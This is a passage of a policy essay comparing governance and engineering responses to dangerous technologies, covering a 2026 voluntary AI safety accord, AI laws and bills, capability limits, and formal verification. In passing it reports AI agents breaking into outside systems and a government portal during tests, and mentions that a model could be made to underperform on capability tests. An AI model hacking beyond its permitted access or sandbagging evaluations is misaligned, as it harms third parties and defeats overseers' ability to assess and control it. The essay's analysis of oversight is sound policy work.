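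2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure that someone acts on them.

The first layer covers biological, chemical and hacking risks, and models that enter systems in unintended ways. It starts during training, so it could catch problems that a review at release would miss.

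The accord had no dates until the companies met the task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed.

| What each company agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan and schedule for introducing technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
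| Adopt basic internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent board committee to check whether it is complying | 31 January 2027 |

The companies had four weeks to hire auditors, a deadline that falls a month before the standards are due. An auditor could start by helping to write the standards, but it would then be checking rules it had helped to write.

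The terms give the auditor a task but apparently no particular right of access. They don't specify whether an auditor may inspect unreleased models, training runs or incident logs, and an auditor who saw only finished products would have missed most of the 2026 incidents. They also don't specify whether anyone outside the company will see the findings. Each company will presumably settle both questions in a contract with an auditor it chooses and pays.

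The accord sets no penalty for a company that fails to comply. Trump called it "morally binding". Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that there is no date for completing an audit and no definition of the "critical areas" that the controls must cover. The government could still pressure a company through export controls or contracts, but the accord does not specify when it would.

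The accord also leaves out important developers. Amazon did not sign it, and two months later published the weights of Ergo, the leading American open-weight model. The accord does not cover the Chinese companies that publish most of the strongest open models.

Basu reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Two weeks before the signing, a coalition of campaign groups had sent the Senate a letter asking for much more, including government-set safety standards, compulsory independent audits, and examination of models before both internal and external deployment (ARI, 2026).

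Some evidence supports the coalition's view that companies shouldn't police themselves. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team is of little use if executives can ignore it, so its value depends largely on whether the board committees are willing to overrule the executives.

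### The laws already passed

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws with legal penalties. California's is SB 53, and New York's is the RAISE Act.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Incident reports | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
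| New York RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Within 72 hours | Penalties of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 | Serious incidents, without undue delay | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and powers to restrict or recall a model |

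The two state laws mainly require developers to publish their safety plans and report safety incidents, and neither requires a licence. The EU Act is stronger, because developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission can take a dangerous model off the EU market. But the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market.

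California's law requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. Its deadlines for reporting critical safety incidents are less useful than they look, because loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The false police tip and the visa applications would probably not have qualified on that ground. The July text of a federal bill, Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act*, counts loss of control and unauthorised access to a model's weights even if nobody is hurt. This definition is better for an early warning system, whose purpose is to learn from failures before they become serious.

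### Three proposals before Congress

The FRONTIER Act is one of three major proposals in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains how the proposals differ.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
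|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who reviews | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| When | No licence required for each release | Before release | Before internal or external deployment |
| Power to block | Government can block dangerous models | No release without approval | Commerce Secretary can block a release and issue emergency orders to halt work |
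| Liability | No special regime reported | No special regime reported | Developers liable for models' unintended actions against third parties |

A licence and a power to block differ mainly in what happens when the regulator does nothing. Under the MONITOR Act, a model would stay unreleased until the regulator approved it, so an understaffed office would delay every release. The FRONTIER Act would apparently let developers release a model unless the government blocked it, so dangerous models would be released if the office were understaffed. The Act sets no binding federal safety standards, which would make it harder for officials to justify blocking a release.

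Of the three, Hashim and colleagues describe only the SAFE AI Act as requiring tests before internal deployment. Even this requirement would leave a gap, because a model can cause harm during the tests themselves. Evaluators working inside the company might notice a badly isolated test system, but an outside organisation that received a finished model would not. In September, Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) praised the idea of placing independent monitors inside the companies.

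The draft's liability rule would help where inspectors miss something. If a company's AI agent broke into a hospital's records during a test, the hospital could seek compensation from the company, which would then have a financial reason to isolate its tests. But liability works poorly for the largest harms, because no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic.

Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months, but the emergency powers would begin almost immediately. Eighteen months is a long wait given how far AI hacking ability advanced in eight months of 2026.

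Proposals in Congress have also moved away from overriding state laws. The original FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A Senate draft in September, described in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), paired a power to block unsafe models with a provision overriding state AI laws. None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws. This pleases campaigners but may have lost votes, since Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the original FRONTIER Act, has not formally signed on to the new version.

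The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, Maloy, and its sponsors published an outline only on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). A new Congress begins in January 2027, so supporters of all three proposals will almost certainly have to start again.

### Agreed limits on capability

On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may surpass human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company could exceed a limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

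Such a limit needs a measure, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. The model assigns a probability *p* to each token that actually comes next. Over N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln *p*)

If a model always gave the correct token a probability of 25%, its perplexity would be 4. At 50% it would be 2, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Because lower scores mean better prediction, a capability limit would be a score that no model could go below without approval. Perplexity takes little computation, and it does not depend on choosing a set of exam questions.

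Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A perplexity limit would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by practising tasks and receiving rewards. Such training can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text.

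GLM-5.3 is evidence for Kaplan's objection, because its gain in hacking ability came from practice after the main training run. A limit based on text prediction might have missed most of that gain. Direct tests of dangerous skills would be harder to evade in this way, but a developer could still make a model underperform on them, and they would cover only the dangers someone had thought of.

Kaplan's figures also suggest that existing law may miss some frontier models. California defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less. If Anthropic counts operations as the statute does, those models fall outside the definition. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. That lower threshold would cover more of them,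 but any fixed threshold becomes less useful as training gets more efficient.

The dispute matters beyond the two companies because the SAFE AI Act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office, require developers to set and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues think this could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Officials could hardly enforce such a limit without an agreed way to measure growth. The draft would also let them limit inputs such as computing power instead, but Kaplan's figures suggest that computing power is a poor guide to capability too.

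### Should an outside body be able to block a model?

One argument for letting an overseer block releases is that companies have incentives not to delay them. A developer that delays a release loses customers to its rivals, and it bears only part of the loss if the model harms strangers. Voluntary commitments do not change these incentives, and the long delays in telling Australia and Philadelphia suggest that companies can't be relied on even to report promptly. An auditor who can only advise may find a serious problem and be unable to stop the company from going ahead.

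A body that can block models would be independent of the companies, but not necessarily of politics or industry. All three proposals put the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose job includes promoting American business. This creates a conflict of interest much like NIH's. Officials might approve models too readily to help the industry, or hold one back to punish a company they dislike. Published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal would reduce both dangers.

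Capture could also happen in less obvious ways. Few people understand frontier models well, and most of them work for the developers or might want to. Evaluators who work inside a company every day may come to see problems as its staff do. Rules that the largest companies help write could burden smaller rivals, although the original FRONTIER Act tried to avoid this by varying its requirements with the developer's size.

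The lack of expertise is a serious objection to outside oversight, but not a decisive one. The UK's AI Security Institute has shown that a government body can hire people who can test the strongest models. However, its work depends on access, which it has to request and a regulator with legal powers could demand. The new US review body for pathogen research faces a similar shortage of independent specialists.

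Slow review is harder to fix. By Raschka's measure, the best open-weight model is about three months behind the frontier. If a regulator took 90 days to review each new model, and the developer could not do its own testing at the same time, the best open-weight model would almost have caught up with a closed model by the time it was released. Short deadlines would help, but they might encourage reviewers to approve models they had not finished examining.

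Opponents of a strong regulator argue that it would let China take the lead in AI. An agreement between the US and Chinese governments would weaken this argument, but in early October Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026)). After meeting President Xi in November, he said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details.

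The argument that foreign competition undermines regulation is much stronger for misuse than for accidents. If an American regulator blocks a model because criminals might use it, the criminals may be able to download a Chinese equivalent a few months later. But when an American company's AI agent breaks into a government portal during a test, stopping the test prevents the harm whatever Chinese developers do. A power to halt unsafe training, testing or internal use at short notice would therefore be easier to justify than requiring a licence for every release. It would also delay fewer models, since most would never need to be stopped.

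## What the cases share, and governance compared with engineering

The dispute over blocking AI models raises questions that recur in all nine cases: how many people must cooperate, who else would pay, how soon others could do the same work, and whether a technical fix exists.

| Case | Tool | Number of actors | Other sources of money | Time until others could repeat the work | Technical fix | Result |
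|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium papers, 1939–1942 | Publication norm | A few laboratories | Foreign governments | Almost none | None | Failed in 1939, held in America from 1940 |
| Recombinant DNA, from 1974 | Voluntary pause, then funding condition | Laboratories worldwide, later companies | Companies | Already possible | Weakened bacteria, containment | Held, then loosened as evidence arrived |
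| Bird flu papers, 2011–2012 | Publication norm (redaction) | Two groups, perhaps a dozen capable laboratories | Irrelevant, as the work was finished | Unknown, but the techniques were not new | Partial (vaccines, drugs) | Full publication |
| Gain-of-function limits, from 2014 | Funding condition | Perhaps a dozen laboratories | Private donors, other countries | Already possible | Partial (containment, vaccines) | Risky and low-risk projects halted alike |
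| Mirror bacteria, from 2024 | Refusal to fund | Nobody known to be trying | Few sponsors could afford it | 10 to 30 years | None adequate | Holding so far |
| DNA synthesis screening, from 2024 | Funding condition on buyers | More than 700 suppliers | Private and foreign buyers | Already possible | Screening software | Not fully in force until October 2027 |
| GPT-2, 2019 | Staged release | Many groups | Donated computing | 6 months | Partial (detectors) | Copied before the last stage, no strong evidence of misuse |
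| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Restricted access | A few AI companies | Private investors | About 5 months for an open-weight model | Patches | Many flaws found, few known patches in open-source code |
| Frontier AI companies, 2026 | Oversight body | Six signatories, plus others in America and China | Private investors | About 3 months for an open-weight model | Partial (filters, isolated tests) | A voluntary accord and a few laws |

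### When the tools held

Success seems to depend more on the number of separate decisions required than on the number of actors. Szilard's plan collapsed although only a few laboratories mattered, while the 1974 pause held across a larger field. Szilard needed agreement in four countries, whereas Breit needed it only from American journals. The US government can influence many DNA suppliers through one rule for their customers.

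Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, looks for similar patterns in a much wider set of bans and concludes that a ban can work if the technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, if few people want it, or if one authority makes and enforces the decision. Few people wanted blinding laser weapons, which governments banned in 1995 before any army had used them. The US government failed to contain strong encryption in the 1990s because many people wanted it and code is easy to copy.

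Mirror bacteria fit the first two of Sandberg's conditions very well, and GPT-2 met none of them. His history also includes a case similar to DNA screening, because in both the government acted on a business that its real targets depended on. In 2006 the United States stopped banks and card companies from processing payments to gambling websites, without outlawing online gambling itself. Some gamblers got around the rule, but no large market aimed at Americans developed.

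Gain-of-function research shows that these conditions are not enough. The field is small and the riskiest work needs special laboratories, but scientists and officials have argued since 2014 about which experiments the rules cover. A rule against building a mirror bacterium is much easier to interpret. I suspect this explains much of why the funding limit on gain-of-function research has caused so much more trouble than the one on mirror bacteria.

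A funder also has less influence if somebody else will pay. In 1996 Congress barred federal money for research that destroys human embryos, and so for most work on embryonic stem cells. Private funders carried on, and some states began paying for the research to keep it from moving abroad. The field is still active in the United States and elsewhere. Sandberg writes of his whole collection that "none of the bans have been watertight".

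Bans can also stop legitimate researchers while others carry on. Sandberg argues that bans affect research more than the technology itself, because researchers work openly and want grants and prestige. Decades of drug prohibition sharply reduced scientific study of the drugs, while criminals kept producing them and invented new ones. The tuberculosis projects that NIH suspended in 2025 are a milder example of the same problem.

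### Collingridge's dilemma

A government that waits for evidence of a technology's harms may act too late to control it easily. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described this problem in 1980. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his argument that while a technology is young and easy to control, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences", but once those consequences are clear, "control has become costly and slow".

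Part of the problem is that a young technology keeps changing. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that a technology's effects become clear only as people build it into products, use it widely and come to depend on it. Regulators who act before then may restrict something harmless, as Watson thought the biologists of 1974 had done.

Some dangers are easier to foresee than Collingridge's dilemma suggests. According to Sandberg, prediction is more reliable when the risk comes from a technology's defining feature. Physicists knew long before anyone built a nuclear bomb that nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones. The case against mirror bacteria similarly rests on their reversed molecules, although nobody knows how severe the harm would be. But experts can miss a danger. In the 1960s Soviet military censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev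 publish his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar, because they saw no military value in it. American engineers translated his book and used it in designing a stealth bomber.

General-purpose AI is probably the hardest of the nine cases to predict, because the same model can write essays and break into networks. In 2019 OpenAI worried about fake news, but by 2026 the urgent problem was hacking. A publication norm designed to limit fake news would have done little to prevent hacking.

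Collingridge thought control was possible despite the dilemma. Genus and Stirling complain that people often cite the dilemma and neglect his remedies, which include keeping several technical options open, choosing systems that tolerate mistakes, and preventing a technology from becoming too entrenched to change. NIH's recombinant DNA rules, which began strict and loosened later, followed this advice fairly well. Hosting an AI model rather than publishing its weights also leaves room for correction.

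This is a reason to lean towards restriction when a release would be irreversible. But restrictions can become entrenched too, since agencies rarely give up powers and scientists who leave a field may not return. Giving a rule an expiry date, or stating what kind of evidence would end it, reduces that risk. Collingridge's approach also depends on people surviving their mistakes and learning from them, which a pandemic or nuclear war might not allow.

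### The case for governance

The best argument for governance is that it can act before a hazard exists. A defence against a new danger may take years to build or be impossible, but no defence is needed if funders refuse to pay for the work that would create the danger.

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) develops this argument by comparing inventions to balls that humanity draws from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody could put it back, because "we can invent but we cannot un-invent".

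Bostrom's main example is a world where anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Physicists did not choose this obstacle, and he thinks we were lucky that it existed.

The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global economic output for over a decade. The danger comes from a combination of three present conditions:

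- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that are strongly illegal.
- No reliable mechanism makes countries cooperate when vital security interests are at stake.
- People have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. That uncertainty is enough for the governance argument, because if one such technology might exist, it makes sense to have some way of slowing down before reaching it.

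Governance can also cover failures that no engineer foresaw. An engineer has to imagine how a safeguard might fail before strengthening it. A funder who refuses to fund work on mirror bacteria doesn't need to know whether they would escape through evolution, a careless technician or a deliberate release. A regulator who could halt an unsafe AI test wouldn't need to predict the configuration mistake that connected Anthropic's models to the internet.

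Finally, governance can stop work that isn't worth the risk. Bostrom's example is research on enriching uranium with lasers. Success might make nuclear power slightly cheaper, but it would also make bomb material easier to produce in a small, hidden plant. Improving laboratory safety would not solve this, because the danger comes from the research succeeding. Stopping the research would sacrifice only a small benefit and would not depend on a filter or containment system working.

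The hypothesis supports the four tools less than it first appears to. Bostrom calls censorship "at best a stopgap". In his imagined world, Szilard can't persuade colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why. One careful developer also achieves little if careless ones follow. Bostrom also thinks a complete halt to technological development would itself be an existential catastrophe.

Bostrom thinks a general solution would require far stronger policing and global governance. In one illustration, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and software monitors the recordings for signs of an attack. Grant conditions and publication norms are far weaker. If a black ball were cheap and easy to use, they would at best delay it. They are more useful for technologies that remain difficult to use, where he recommends targeted measures such as background checks in some biology laboratories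 and leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies.

Even good vetting has limits. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who want mass destruction might reduce the risk from easily used weapons by only 5% or 10%. We don't know how destructive such a weapon would be, and if one person could destroy everything with it, halving the number of willing users would hardly help. Vetting could matter much more in the first few years, when only specialists in certain laboratories could use the technology. This is a reasonable argument for restricting access, as long as somebody uses those years to develop a better safeguard.

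### The case for engineering

Engineering can work without everyone's consent. A vaccine protects people even if some laboratories disapprove of it, whereas a publication norm fails if one laboratory publishes. A vaccine also helps protect against people who ignore the rules, who are often the people we most need protection from.

One supporter may be enough to start the work. Sandberg points out that the unilateralist's curse becomes a blessing when the action is beneficial. Suppose 20 funders independently consider a good vaccine project, and each has a 10% chance of recognising its value. The chance that at least one pays for it is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%.

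Engineering also keeps the benefits of the technology. A ban on AI models that find software flaws would have taken them away from defenders as well. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped a partner bank detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone broke into a customer's email and made fake phone calls. That is one anecdote from the model's developer, but it shows the kind of benefit a blanket ban would lose.

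Since dangerous and protective technologies often arrive at different times, a funder can try to change the order. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, call for delaying technologies that increase risk and speeding up those that reduce it. They distinguish three kinds of risk-reducing technology:

| Kind | What it does | Example from the nine cases |
|---|---|---|
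| Safety technology | Changes the risky technology itself | Bacteria that can't survive outside the laboratory |
| Defensive technology | Reduces the harm without changing the risky technology | Vaccines against a pathogen |
| Substitute technology | Provides the same benefit with less risk | Mirror-image drugs made by chemists, without a mirror cell |

The order in which technologies arrive can matter even if all of them arrive eventually. Sandberg imagines a history in which vaccines came before long sea voyages and could have prevented the epidemics that Europeans brought to the Americas. According to an earlier abstract of *Differential technology development* (2022), differential development may still help late in the spread of a harmful technology. Most of the governance tools are weaker by then.

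The policy also meets less opposition, because scientists resist cuts but welcome new money. However, funders have to predict which technologies will be protective, and Collingridge's dilemma applies to that prediction too. Sandbrink and colleagues present their approach as one way to find options, not as a replacement for broader governance. Bostrom, who proposed the underlying principle, notes that it can't solve cases where the defence is much harder to build than the weapon.

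Not every problem has a technical fix. Sandberg, drawing on work by Sarewitz and Nelson, lists three conditions that make one likely to succeed. The fix should act directly on the cause of the problem, people should be able to agree on whether it works, and it should improve on existing technology. A software patch meets all three, but a detector for AI-written fake news is weaker on the first, because readers may believe false stories whoever wrote them.

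A technical fix also works only if people use it properly. In the 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with locks that required a code. Sandberg recounts that the armed forces resented the locks, were slow to introduce them, and may have set some codes to a string of zeros. The design was good, but it needed a functioning oversight body to enforce its use.

### An example with 100 laboratories

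A simple calculation shows how much the choice can depend on where restricted work goes. Suppose 100 laboratories do a dangerous kind of research, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of a serious escape. If escapes are independent, the chance of at least one over *t* years is

P = 1 − (1 − *q*)^(*n* × *t*)

where *n* is the number of laboratories and *q* the yearly chance for each. Over ten years this gives 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

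Suppose a funding condition closes 90 of the laboratories. The risk drops to about 10%. But if ten new laboratories open in places with weaker safety rules, and each has a 1% yearly chance of an escape, the total risk rises to 1 − (0.999^100 × 0.99^100), or about 67%, which is slightly higher than before the restriction.

| What happens | Chance of at least one serious escape in ten years |
|---|---|
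| All 100 laboratories continue as before | 63% |
| 90 close and nothing replaces them | 10% |
| 90 close, and 10 less careful laboratories open elsewhere | 67% |
| 90 close, and 10 equally careful laboratories open elsewhere | 18% |
| All 100 continue, each ten times safer | 10% |

Closing 90 laboratories, each with a 0.1% chance of an escape per year, prevents an average of 0.09 escapes per year. Each less careful laboratory adds 0.01, so nine of them cancel that reduction. In general, if displaced laboratories are *k* times as risky as the originals, a restriction increases the total risk once more than one in *k* of the closed laboratories reopens elsewhere.

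Supporters of governance can point to the second row, where the risk falls by more than 80% without a new invention. They can fairly add that displacement is an argument for wider agreement, since the total would be 18% instead of 67% if foreign funders demanded the same safety standards. Displacement is also not automatic. The Harvard team that took its insulin experiment to England in 1978 went there for stricter containment, and a mirror bacterium would be too expensive for most sponsors to take over.

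Better containment depends on cooperation almost as much as a ban does. Supporters of engineering can point to the last row, where the total is the same 10% with all 100 laboratories open. But that figure assumes that somebody can make the laboratories ten times safer and that every one of them adopts the improvement. If ten careless laboratories open elsewhere without it, the total is again about 67%.

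A defence that works outside the laboratory, such as a vaccine, can limit the harm from an escape wherever it starts. With 100 ordinary laboratories and ten careless ones, the chance of a serious escape is about 87%. A vaccine that stopped nine in ten escapes from becoming serious would cut this to 18%. The claim that engineering works without consent is therefore much more convincing for vaccines and hospital equipment than for air locks.

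The calculation gives no value to the research that the 90 laboratories would have done, which might include the vaccine. It treats all escapes as equally bad and assumes that laboratories fail independently, although many might share a faulty piece of equipment or a bad training manual. It also covers only accidents. Closing the laboratories or making them safer would not stop someone who misuses a published result without ever working in one of them. The displacement figures are invented, and none of the nine cases provides a good measurement of how much restricted work moves and how careful its new hosts are. This is a serious gap in the evidence for either side.

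### Resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want to make it central. They expect capable models to stay widely available, so they look for defences beyond restricting access and training models to behave well.

They still see some value in delay, but object to treating the status quo as the goal. In medicine, for instance, clinical trials may hold up new drugs more than discovery does, so they want to ask how to speed up testing. The same question matters for pandemic defence, since a vaccine that AI designs in a day protects nobody until regulators approve it and factories make it.

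Kapoor and colleagues' argument is good, but it assumes that human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society, and the same limit would slow efforts to build resilience. Hospitals, power companies and volunteer programmers have to reorganise, while a small criminal group can start using a new model on the day it comes out. The slow patching of open-source software during Project Glasswing suggests that defenders may well fall behind attackers for a while.

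The case for resilience is strongest when each harm is small enough for a society to absorb, as with bank fraud or attacks on individual companies. Resilience measures such as stockpiling masks are still worth taking against a pandemic, but they are a poor reason to permit an experiment that might start one.

### Cheaper proofs that software is safe

The comparison between governance and engineering can shift when engineering takes less effort. Software is the clearest recent example. Programmers normally test for flaws, but testing can't show that none remain. In formal verification, a computer checks each step of a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property for every input in a defined range. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) notes that this used to take years of expert effort, which made it impractical for most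 projects.

In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of reusable code. They started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs and watch for crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes how they turned the expected result of each test into a precise statement about the compiled program, the version a machine runs. Claude wrote the proofs, and a proof checker called Rocq verified them. Claude also patched some bugs. The project took a few weeks.

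The proofs cover 239 starting points for tests and show that, for any input under 64 megabytes, each test program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. This is a much stronger guarantee than any number of successful tests could provide. It remains useful after Mythos Preview because even an attacker with a better model can't find flaws that the proofs have ruled out.

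However, the proofs apply only to programs that do one thing at a time, with a fixed amount of memory, on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V chip. Other bugs may remain in the same libraries, and a program could pass this test and still let a user log in with the wrong password.

Some of these limits are already loosening. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a similar proof for a complete program on x86 chips, which are harder to model but far more common. Zellic, a security firm, believes this is the first published proof of its kind. Because the proof is about compiled code, nobody has to trust the compiler, the software that translates a programmer's text into machine instructions.

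Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about these methods but wants people to stop calling software "formally verified", because they can only verify particular properties of a program. A computer can check the proof, but people still have to check that the stated property is the one they wanted and that the model matches the real machine. Experts used to do this slowly, through peer review and by building on each other's systems, and some verified systems still had bugs. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of verified software by perhaps a thousand, so this checking may become the new bottleneck.

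The proof project is also still small. Anthropic's dashboard lists reported flaws in 680 open-source projects, more than five times the number of libraries in the proof project. A proof may also no longer hold after the next change to the code. But the cost of preventing one important class of flaw has fallen a lot. For this kind of risk, funding proofs and the people who check them would probably improve safety more than another few months of restricted access.

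Most of the other risks have no comparable remedy. A proof of safety needs an exact description of the system and of what counts as failure, and programmers have both for memory errors in compiled code. Biologists have no such description of how a new virus would spread or how an immune system would respond to a mirror bacterium. Phone scams that imitate a familiar voice exploit people's trust, which nobody can fix by repairing code. Proofs could help isolate an AI model during tests, but nobody can yet write down everything a well-behaved agent should and shouldn't do.

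Bostrom suggests that a technology to protect against nuclear weapons may never exist. Governments have instead relied on controlling materials and equipment. Sandberg notes that keeping the general science secret proved impossible, but that controls on raw materials and key components were workable because bombs are so difficult to build. He adds that even these controls have depended more on political pressure than on law.
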